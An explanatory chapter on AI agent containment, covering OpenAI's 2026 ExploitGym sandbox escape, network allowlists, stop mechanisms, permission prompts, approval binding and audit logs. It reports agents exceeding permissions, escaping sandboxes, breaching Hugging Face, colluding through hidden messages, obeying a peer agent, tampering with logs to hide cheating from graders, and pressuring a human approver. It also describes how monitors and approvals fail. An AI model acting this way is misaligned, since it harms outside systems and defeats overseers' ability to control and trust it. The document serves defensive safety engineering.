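Agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let containers contact a package service on its own network, a copy of Artifactory. As OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the service itself had internet access so that it could download packages.

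The agents in the intrusion were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents exceeded their permissions to look for the answers online and complete the tasks, and no attacker was involved. The intrusion didn't improve their scores. Most agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would accept, but they wrongly believed that the grader also checked how they had found it.

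### Which barriers held

The agents got out of the sandbox by using previously unknown flaws in the package service to send requests to sites they chose. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live system. They also took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

| Barrier at OpenAI | What happened |
|---|---|
| Block on direct internet access | Held when an agent tested it on 9 July |
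| Sandbox around the agent's code | Failed, as two agents took control of the virtual machine beneath it |
| Package service as a route for software only | Failed through flaws in the service |
| Separation of agents working on different tasks | Failed, as agents left each other messages in the package service |
| Repairs to the package service on 5 and 6 July | Closed the known flaws, but agents found others |

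One agent had full control of its virtual machine and still couldn't connect to the internet directly, so the block was a control against direct connections. But OpenAI needed to prevent all unauthorized contact with the internet, which also relied on the package service. That service was a large third-party product, and many workloads shared a credential for it, so it was far from the small, analysable mechanism that Anderson's panel had in mind.

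The repairs show the limits of fixing flaws one at a time. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the routes it knew were vulnerable. The first few attempts to get out through the rebuilt service failed. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

Hugging Face's own barriers also had mixed results, according to OpenAI. Network protections blocked outside access to some of its code repositories until the agents used stolen credentials to join its private network. A network rule that admits anyone with the right credential works only while that credential is protected. In another case, an agent used a worker's credential to read information about that worker's machine, but the system denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

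The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal confirmed that the agents had not compromised its platform or the isolation between its customers.

### What an allowlist entry can reach

OpenAI had permitted one internal service, but the agents could reach whatever that service could reach. Let *D*(*x*) be the set of destinations that *x* may contact directly, and call its members *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. In the worst case, *x* can reach

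reach(*x*) = *D*(*x*) ∪ reach(*s*₁) ∪ … ∪ reach(*s*ₙ)

If a container may contact only the package service, *D* has one member. If the network lets that service contact any website, the container's reach is the entire internet. This is a worst case because it assumes that an agent can make every service do whatever the network permits. A service that works correctly will refuse most such requests, but the operator is then relying on the service, rather than the network, to block them.

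Suppose the shop gives its agent a sandbox where it can analyse orders with its own code. The shop blocks direct internet access and considers adding several services to the allowlist.

| Allowlist entry | What the service can contact | What the agent could reach through it |
|---|---|---|
| Order database | Nothing outside the shop | Nothing outside the shop |
| Package service stocked in advance | Nothing outside the shop | Nothing outside the shop |
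| Package service that downloads on request | Package sites, or any site if nothing limits it | The same sites |
| Mail server | Mail servers everywhere | Any email address |

The mail server is the worst choice because it normally delivers mail to any address, which makes it dangerous even without a flaw. The shop would have to enforce its rule on recipients in the mail server, or leave the server off the list and keep email as a separate tool.

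A package service that downloads on request is safer if a firewall lets it reach only a few package sites. OpenAI seems to have lacked an effective limit like this, because agents could use the service to contact arbitrary sites. Stocking the service with packages in advance is safer still, but someone then has to predict which ones the agents will need.

### The redesign

In a post from August 2026, OpenAI says it first responded by pausing its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code. On 20 July, it also began blocking all outbound access from the research sandboxes, and it later removed the package service from them.

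The longer-term design puts two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster of machines. If an agent breaks out of its sandbox, the cluster's isolation should still block it. OpenAI says the aim is to ensure that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to open a path to the internet.

Two layers achieve this only if they don't depend on the same component. If both allowed access to the same package service, an agent that took over that service would get past both. OpenAI is therefore isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still contact. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly. The only exception is a cached service for specific jobs.

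High-risk code must also run inside virtual machines. An ordinary container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host machine, while a virtual machine has its own. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to get from a container to its host. A virtual machine makes such an escape harder, although the software that separates it from its host can have flaws too.

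The redesign also stops workloads from changing their own network boundary, because a firewall can't reliably contain an agent that has permission to reconfigure it. This change responds to another event on 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. They created load balancers, which direct outside traffic to internal machines, and may have exposed part of OpenAI's infrastructure to the internet.

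In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups the findings into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Such tests find flaws that people have missed, but as Anderson's panel argued, a failed attack does not show that no route remains.

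### Four warnings before the shutdown

OpenAI had several chances to stop the July intrusion before it began. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

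The third warning came on 5 July, after heavy use by agents crashed the package service. Responders found that someone had gained administrator access to the service, and they made the repairs described above. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge didn't know about the message exchange or didn't grasp its importance, even though responders had identified it eight days earlier.

The alert that led to a shutdown came on 19 July, eleven days after agents regained internet access and six days after the main intrusion ended. On 20 July, OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and linked them to the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had already disclosed.

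In the first three cases, OpenAI had evidence of misbehaviour but did not stop the model for good. An alert is a control only for the property "someone receives a warning". Preventing further harm also requires a decision and a working way to carry it out:

time the agent keeps running = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

OpenAI has since set time limits for the first two stages. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

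### The September incident

On 20 September 2026, a model in training gained limited internet access through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. DNS is easy to overlook because programs use it in the background before they contact a site. Much like the package service, it is also shared and has connections beyond the sandbox.

Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, about nine tenths of the total time.

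This happened less than four weeks after OpenAI published its redesign. It shows that an operator can't assume a network block is complete just because it was designed to be. It isn't strong evidence against having two independent layers, because OpenAI was still introducing the new controls in August and a configuration error may have left a gap in either layer or both.

OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, as The Insider reports in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

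### A stop that doesn't depend on the run

OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a 9 November 2026 announcement of Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. The Insider describes how it works. Every research task has an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before it produces output. Control Room denies permission if someone has stopped the task. The software stores each permission for a short time, so output can continue for up to 35 seconds after the decision to stop.

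If a fault or an attack takes Control Room down, every request to a model waits until the service returns. This is a fail-safe default of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. When OpenAI made the announcement, it already used this setting for frontier research and planned to extend it to other research within days. The stop also works from the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't rely on each research team to build its own shutdown.

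An agent might still get around it by running a model outside the system. OpenAI says it continually checks for this. Control Room must also be secure against agents that forge permissions, because blocking all output during an outage doesn't help if the service appears to be working.

Control Room would have cut the September run from about 165 minutes to less than 16, assuming the same 15-minute detection time and an immediate decision to stop. Even 35 seconds is too long for some actions, such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

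Stopping a model also leaves its earlier work in place. In July, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Agents running a different model had already found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. A shutdown procedure therefore has to revoke credentials and remove whatever the agents installed.

### Replaying the July events

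OpenAI's monitors are language models that read an agent's tool calls and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. They look for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to bypass safeguards. Before July, OpenAI had used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the evaluations in which the intrusion began. The company says in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". Evaluations of hacking skill with safeguards switched off seem to belong in that group.

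When OpenAI later applied its current monitoring to the July events, it found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, leaving ample time to apply the 30-minute rule. The result is encouraging but probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make its retrospective monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour. An unfamiliar kind may be harder to spot. The replay also can't show how on-call staff would have responded to the alert, and in June they received one and let the run continue.

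OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports OpenAI's figure for the compute required. Like the shop's email classifier, such a monitor has an error rate, and its usefulness also depends on the records it reads. OpenAI found that agents had tried to alter their logs, but none of the attempts it observed changed what the monitors received.

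### A hundredfold drop in attempts

The models in the July evaluations ran with simple, generic instructions. In production, customers use OpenAI's models with a more elaborate harness and a system prompt that tells them to stay within bounds. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often models try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. With the production harness and prompt, that rate could fall more than 100-fold.

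OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. Its report attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another. The report gives no separate figures for the harness and the prompt, so the reduction from written instructions alone is unknown.

Even so, a reduction of this size would be very valuable because fewer attempts mean fewer chances to find a flaw and fewer alerts for staff to investigate. But the reduction wouldn't contain an agent that still made an attempt. If 10% of runs attacked infrastructure under the simple instructions, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.1%, or ten attacks in 10,000 runs. The July agents also shared their discoveries, so one agent's success could help many others.

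Their messages show how easily an agent's restraint can fail. Some agents refused to join the intrusion. Another paused, writing that it should not harm real infrastructure outside its task, but went ahead after a different agent posted a message telling it to. It treated that message as permission, although the message had no more authority than an instruction in a customer's email.

OpenAI also tested its auto-review feature, in which a second model examines tool calls that need extra permissions and does so before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run that OpenAI tested. Unlike the prompt, auto-review can block an action or ask a person to confirm it. It can miss some dangerous actions, so a network block is still needed behind it.

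### OpenAI's position in November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company concluded from the July incident that sandboxing alone can't constrain highly capable models, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside restricted sandboxes and virtual machines with further boundaries in the network and the cloud. The work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

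Isolation this strict is practical during training because OpenAI can prepare much of what a model needs. It is much harder once employees use the model for their work. IT之家 reports that employees can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, and that OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, protections in the surrounding system and live monitoring. For these agents, rules on tools, credentials and data flow have to provide more of the protection that a network block provides in training.

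Most of the evidence about these safeguards comes from OpenAI itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures in a structured way before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to its models and systems. One of them, the evaluation group METR, will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest frontier reinforcement learning run. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

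On 30 November, OpenAI proposed requiring AI developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before their models pass successive capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Monitoring worked in September, when the alert came within 15 minutes, so the criteria would also need to test whether the developer can stop a model after catching it misbehaving.

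## Approvals: permission prompts in coding agents

Control Room can stop a run within 35 seconds, but it can't undo what the model has already done. When a tool call needs approval, the harness holds it before it runs until a person or another program allows it. Because coding agents need a shell, they depend on approvals more than the shop's support agent does. Anthropic's Claude Code originally showed the user a permission prompt by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since 14 August, where a second model reviews the actions instead of the user.

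An approval protects against a misbehaving agent only if the action can't run without it, the action that runs is the one the approver accepted, and the approver can judge what the action will do.

### How people answer the prompts

Users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's August post gives 97%. Most commands are harmless, so these figures don't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, which may mean that they read plans more closely or that plans need changing more often.

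An experiment in the August post is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work in a coding environment built for the study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts.

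This decline is called approval fatigue. The testers' own projects were not at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making an automated reviewer the default. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is low.

One remedy is to prompt users less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox in which Claude Code can work freely within set boundaries. Anthropic found that it cut prompts by 84% in internal use. According to Claude Code's documentation, however, the built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run at set points) run outside the sandbox, directly on the user's machine. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since argued for fixed limits on files, networks and the execution environment instead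 of relying on prompts or the model alone.

The cost of reviewing is easy to estimate. If a developer gets *n* prompts a day and spends *t* seconds on each, a share *p* of them is dangerous, and the developer catches a share *c* of those, then

reviewing time = *n* × *t*

expected misses = *n* × *p* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose a developer gets 200 prompts a day, spends ten seconds on each, and one of the 200 is dangerous. The table uses Anthropic's catch rates and assumes that the sandbox removes only harmless prompts.

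| Reviewer | Prompts for the person | Time per day | Misses in 20 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, average catch rate (13.6%) | 200 | 33 minutes | 17.3 of 20 |
| Person, late in a session (5%) | 200 | 33 minutes | 19 of 20 |
| Person with a sandbox, early-session rate (17%) | 32 | 5 minutes | 16.6 of 20 |
| Claude Code's reviewing model (89%) | 0 | None | 2.2 of 20 |

The assumed rate of one dangerous command a day is deliberately high, and a lower rate would reduce the number of missed commands in proportion. In this calculation, the sandbox barely changes that number but saves a lot of time. A developer who still spent 33 minutes a day on approvals could give each of the 32 prompts about a minute. The experiment doesn't show how much that would improve the catch rate.

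### Actions that can't run without approval

Many users have turned off some permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%, and rules that allow interpreters such as Python or Node at another 43%. The two kinds of rule are nearly equivalent in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

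For these users, the prompt no longer controls the commands that matter most. Auto mode therefore ignores the broad rules while it is on, but still applies narrow ones, such as a rule that allows a code formatter.

The agent must also be unable to approve its own requests, a principle called separation of duties. This is hard to achieve when a coding agent runs in the developer's own account, because the agent may be able to edit the permission settings or use a credential that approves changes. Anthropic's reviewing model has a rule against changes to the agent's own permission settings, but the model can miss such a change. Storing the settings where the agent can't write to them prevents it from editing them, even if the model misses the attempt.

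The approval screen needs protection too. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) requires a channel where the agent can neither display anything nor answer prompts. Weng considers a plain terminal on a shared machine the weakest option and confirmation through a separate channel the strongest.

The shop's payment service should require an approval for every refund above 50 euros, and only an employee's account should be able to create that approval. The key that the harness uses for refunds must not have this permission, so that even an agent that obtained the key couldn't approve its own refund.

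### Running exactly what the person approved

Products often run something other than what the user approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines seventeen security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all describing flaws the vendors have fixed. In twelve, the approval never covered what ran, for example because the user saw a command without some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. The command that started the script stayed the same, so comparing its text with the approval would not have caught the change.

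Santos-Grueiro found that two widely used pieces of agent software, LangChain's approval component and the OpenHands toolkit, don't recheck the approval policy or the state of outside systems when a tool runs. LangChain's component matches decisions to waiting calls by their position, and OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms.

Suppose the shop's developers use a coding agent to tidy the order database. At 14:00, the agent proposes to delete every order marked "abandoned". Forty orders match, and an employee approves. At 14:05, a routine import marks thousands of old orders as abandoned. At 14:10, the approved command runs unchanged and deletes 40,000 orders, even though the agent may have done nothing wrong.

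The shop can prevent this by attaching the approval to the effect:

1. The harness runs a read-only query that lists the 40 matching orders, each with a version number that changes whenever the order changes.
2. The approval service creates a record with the tool, the exact arguments, the database and table, the 40 order numbers and their versions. It adds an expiry time of 14:15 and a random number that can be used only once.
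3. The service shows the employee the contents of this record, not the agent's description of them.
4. If the employee accepts, the service adds the employee's name and signs the record.
5. At 14:10, the database checks the signature and the expiry time, that nobody has withdrawn the approval, and that the random number is unused. It then locks the table and runs the query again.
6. If every order that now matches is on the approved list with the same version, the database deletes the matching orders and marks the random number as used. Otherwise it deletes nothing, and the agent has to ask again.

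The last two steps must form a single transaction, meaning that either all of it happens or none of it does and nothing else can change the orders in between. If *A* is the set of approved orders with their versions and *E* is the set that the command would delete now, the condition is

*E* ⊆ *A*

Checking only the number of orders isn't enough, as the table shows.

| Change before the deletion runs | Approval covers the command only | Approval covers the command and the count | Approval covers the listed orders |
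|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 orders match | Deletes 40,000 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 40 different orders match | Deletes the wrong 40 | Deletes the wrong 40 | Refuses |
| Three of the 40 are already gone | Deletes 37 | Refuses | Deletes 37 |

A sample approval in course slides from UT Austin similarly limits how a quiz can be published. The approval lists the quiz, the students, the opening and closing times and a fingerprint of the questions, and it requires that nobody has attempted the quiz yet.

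*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls the database failure stale consent. The paper's system, EffectGuard, works out an action's effects in a dry run, asks the user to approve those effects and checks them again just before execution. The researchers tested it on 1,377 tool calls proposed by real models in four simulated settings. When approvals were tied to a tool, a session or the arguments, 7.8% of the proposals had unsafe effects broader than the user had approved, compared with none under EffectGuard. Requiring that nothing had changed was equally safe but blocked harmless cases, like the one with 37 orders.

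A simpler solution is to write the 40 order numbers into the command before asking for approval. The paper found that calls that name their targets directly create far fewer chances for stale consent. However, the arguments could be fixed in advance in only 49.0% of cases, and this approach could still fail if a name later pointed to something else.

Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, seals an approval cryptographically:

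seal = MAC*ₖ*(*a*, *π*(*z*), *n*)

Here *a* is the exact action and *z* is the state of the system at the time of approval. The function *π* selects the facts the permission depends on, *n* is the single-use number, and MAC*ₖ* is a code that only a holder of the secret key *k* can compute. At execution, a trusted component recomputes the action and the facts, compares them with the seal and uses up *n*.

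Shu took 10,302 tool calls recorded on AgentDojo and simulated changes between approval and execution. In 4,403 cases, the change should have cancelled the permission. A check at approval time let all of these calls through because it ran before the changes. Sealing only the action let 60.5% of them through, and sealing only the state let 39.0% through. Sealing both stopped every invalid call and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. With a lasting record of used numbers, the process took a median of 21.1 milliseconds.

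These tests checked facts that the seal was designed to cover. In a broader set of 2,560 attacks that other researchers wrote, 25% still had an invalid effect because *π* omitted facts such as where the data came from. The cryptography works, but someone has to choose the right facts for it to cover. For the order database, a seal that omitted the version numbers would fail to detect a customer's payment for one of the 40 orders if the order's status hadn't changed yet.

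The facts must also belong to the same approval. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a support ticket with two approvals. Approval 3 is still valid but covers version 7 of the ticket, and approval 4 covers the current version 8 but has been revoked. If software checks separately whether any approval is valid and whether any approval covers the current version, both checks pass, even though no approval permits the change.

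Expiry matters most when approvals and data are in separate systems. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service can issue a single-use reservation that the data system checks for itself. The reservation may remain usable after someone withdraws the original approval, but only until it expires, so a short expiry limits the damage.

Asking the agent to check whether its approval still stands is not enough. Santos-Grueiro gave agents a system prompt that allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions held, then altered the approval or a condition during the task. Without a notice about the alteration, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 of 36. In 22 of each model's runs, the agent had no tool that could reveal the alteration, but in the other 14, GPT still completed the change eight times and Sonnet nine times. With a notice,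 the totals fell to one for GPT and zero for Sonnet. Notices are therefore a very good advisory check for these models, but the system that carries out the action must also check that the approval still stands.

### What the approver has to see

Binding doesn't help if the approver misunderstood the action. Many coding agents write the summary that the user approves, so the display itself may be misleading. An attack called Lies-in-the-Loop exploits this by showing a harmless description while a different action runs. Weng proposes having a separate program generate the display from the action itself and label the agent's own account as untrusted.

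That program has to work out what a command does, which is often difficult. If it can't, Weng wants it to tell the user that it can't inspect the command. He tested a prototype on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs. The prototype let 10.0% through without a warning, all involving programs on its list of trusted tools. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% of commands as uninspectable. A longer list of trusted tools would reduce the prompts but let more abuse through. The prototype also assumes, but doesn't enforce, that the agent has no other route to an action and can't interfere with the display.

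Displaying a single command accurately may still not be enough. In the Tether example, the agent's second upload looks just like its first, but by then the report contains the confidential inventory. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends showing the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and the combined result of that action and the relevant earlier steps. Each claim should link to its evidence, and the display should show where evidence is missing.

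A shop employee who sees only "Refund 60 euros for a damaged parcel?" has little reason to say no. The screen could also show that the agent was instructed to refund damaged goods only after the customer sends a photo, and that this customer has sent none. It could add that this would be the fourth such refund to the same person this month, with links to the other three. The harness should take all of this from the shop's records.

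Approvers may also have to resist pressure from the agent. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in summer 2026, an agent pressured a human maintainer, who refused. One refusal doesn't show how often a tired or hurried reviewer would do the same. Organisations can reduce the pressure by keeping the agent's arguments off the approval screen and blocking repeated requests unless the facts have changed.

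### A second model as the approver

In the version of auto mode that Anthropic describes in its engineering post, actions such as reading files and editing files within the project go ahead without review. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews the rest, including shell commands and web requests. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.

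The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. So the agent can't use its explanations to persuade the reviewer, and text injected through a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. This gives the reviewer some of the independence that separation of duties requires. The reviewer can still misjudge a tool call that the agent has written to look harmless.

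| Test | Quick answer only | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases of overreach) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most of the needless refusals but misses dangerous actions more often. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

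An agent that is refused can try something else. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Repeated attempts at the same action aren't independent, and Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer approach, so the true figure may be much lower. But the limit on refusals matters, because an agent that keeps trying can have a better chance of getting through than the miss rate for a single action suggests.

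In the experiment with paid testers, the model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Adding an inattentive person to the model would therefore have made little difference, since 110 dangerous commands would still have got through even if both had reviewed every command.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, separately created attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

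According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, auto-review in Codex decides in the user's place only when the agent asks to cross the boundary of its sandbox, and the sandbox's limits stay the same. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. The reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it sees, a higher rate than Claude Code's users. Neither rate shows much about the quality of the reviews unless we know how many requests were dangerous.

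Trajectory Labs compared the two products in July 2026, in an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic. It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each.

| Agent | Second model reviewing | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0% | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The Claude models resisted nearly all of the attacks without a reviewer, so the figures don't show that Anthropic's reviewer is better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's auto-review prevented about 70% of the attacks that succeeded against Codex without it. The test also left out both companies' own browser protections, and OpenAI had released a new version of auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

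A second model can serve as a control if the agent can't skip it, though it will make some errors. Anthropic's figures make a good case for using one instead of a person who clicks through hundreds of prompts. The figures don't cover people who carefully review a few serious actions, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In the PocketOS deletion, a prompt that named the production volume and its backups would have justified a few minutes of human review.

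### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures should match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which raises much the same concern as approval fatigue.

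Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, but for certain remote biometric identification systems, it generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the date for the listed uses from August 2026. The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, and a coding agent's status depends on its use.

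The Act sets no minimum catch rate for human overseers, so a company that relies on them needs to measure its own overseers' rate. Like Anthropic's vendor, it could occasionally show reviewers a dangerous request that can't run and count how many refuse it.

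## Audit records: what survives an agent that edits its own traces

To measure how often its reviewers catch dangerous requests, a company needs a record of what they saw and decided. It also needs a record of what an agent did after approval, because the agent's own account isn't reliable enough, as the false claim about Replit's rollback showed. An audit record is useful against a misbehaving agent only if the agent can't keep entries out of it or change them later.

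### Two logs

While reviewing the July intrusion, OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to keep automated graders from seeing that they had cheated to get an answer. The models described these attempts openly in their chain of thought, and OpenAI saw little sign that they also tried to mislead human reviewers. None of the observed attempts changed the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors read.

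The word "observed" limits this result, because a perfect alteration might leave nothing to observe. The agents could interfere with their own working copy of the conversation and print misleading text, but they probably failed because software outside their reach kept the copy that the monitors used. If so, a more skilful agent would also have failed unless it first broke into that software.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's files to answer employees' questions, had a weaker log. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes read and summarised a file without the access appearing in the customer's audit log. Whether it appeared depended on the form of Copilot's answer, and a user could ask for a form that kept the access out of the log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't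 Tell You*, Korman found the problem by accident while testing a product that relied on the log, so ordinary use could have left gaps too.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it in August 2025. The company told Korman it had no plans to disclose the flaw, although another researcher had reported the same problem a year earlier. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Microsoft informed neither its customers nor the public. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) records no specific harm, but this is weak reassurance because a company would normally look for improper access to its files in the same log that had the gaps.

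The two cases differ mainly in where the log entry came from. OpenAI's agents tried to change a record that other software was keeping. Microsoft's entry depended on the assistant's output, so the record could fail without any tampering. The symptoms suggest that Copilot's logging took its list of files from the finished answer. If the file store had logged each file it supplied, the wording of the answer would not have affected the record.

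Unalterable storage wouldn't have helped Microsoft's customers, because the missing entries had never existed.

### Four properties of a reliable record

A reliable audit record is complete, accurate when written, unalterable afterwards and attributable. These properties need different mechanisms, and a log can have some of them without the others.

| Property | What it means | Main mechanism | How it can still fail |
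|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every action has an entry | Capture at the enforcement point, with an entry before the action runs | The agent acts by another route |
| Accurate when written | The entry matches what happened | The harness copies the actual call, and the outside system reports the result | Someone takes over the harness |
| Unalterable afterwards | The entry stays as it was | Append-only storage under another account | Someone gains control of that account |
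| Attributable | The entry identifies who acted | Signatures, with a separate identity for each agent | Agents share or steal a key |

The enforcement point should write the log entry, because a logging tool that the support agent had to call would be only an advisory check.

The record also has to cover changes to the system around the agent. Knowles (2026) reports in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log some administrative actions for at least four weeks in 2025, including some that concerned sharing, authentication and logging settings. A company that finds a period with few or no log entries therefore needs to know whether anyone changed the logging settings.

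Timing matters too. If the harness writes its entry after a refund and crashes in between, the shop has paid out money without a record. A safer sequence has four steps:

1. The harness writes an entry with the order, the amount and the agent's identity, marked "about to run".
2. The log store confirms that it has saved the entry.
3. The harness sends the refund request to the payment service.
4. The harness adds a second entry with the payment service's answer.

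If a crash leaves an entry without an answer, an employee can tell which refund to check. The harness should refuse the refund if the log store doesn't confirm the first entry. Otherwise an agent that can fill the log's disk or overload its server can act without leaving a record. This rule means that a broken log stops refunds, and the shop may find it unacceptable to apply the same rule to harmless actions such as looking up an opening time.

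The audit entry for a refund should contain the arguments that the harness sent to the payment service and the result that the service returned. The agent's summary of the arguments is worth keeping only in a separate field, labelled as the agent's statement. That way, an agent that tells a customer "I have refunded you" can't create a record of a refund that never happened.

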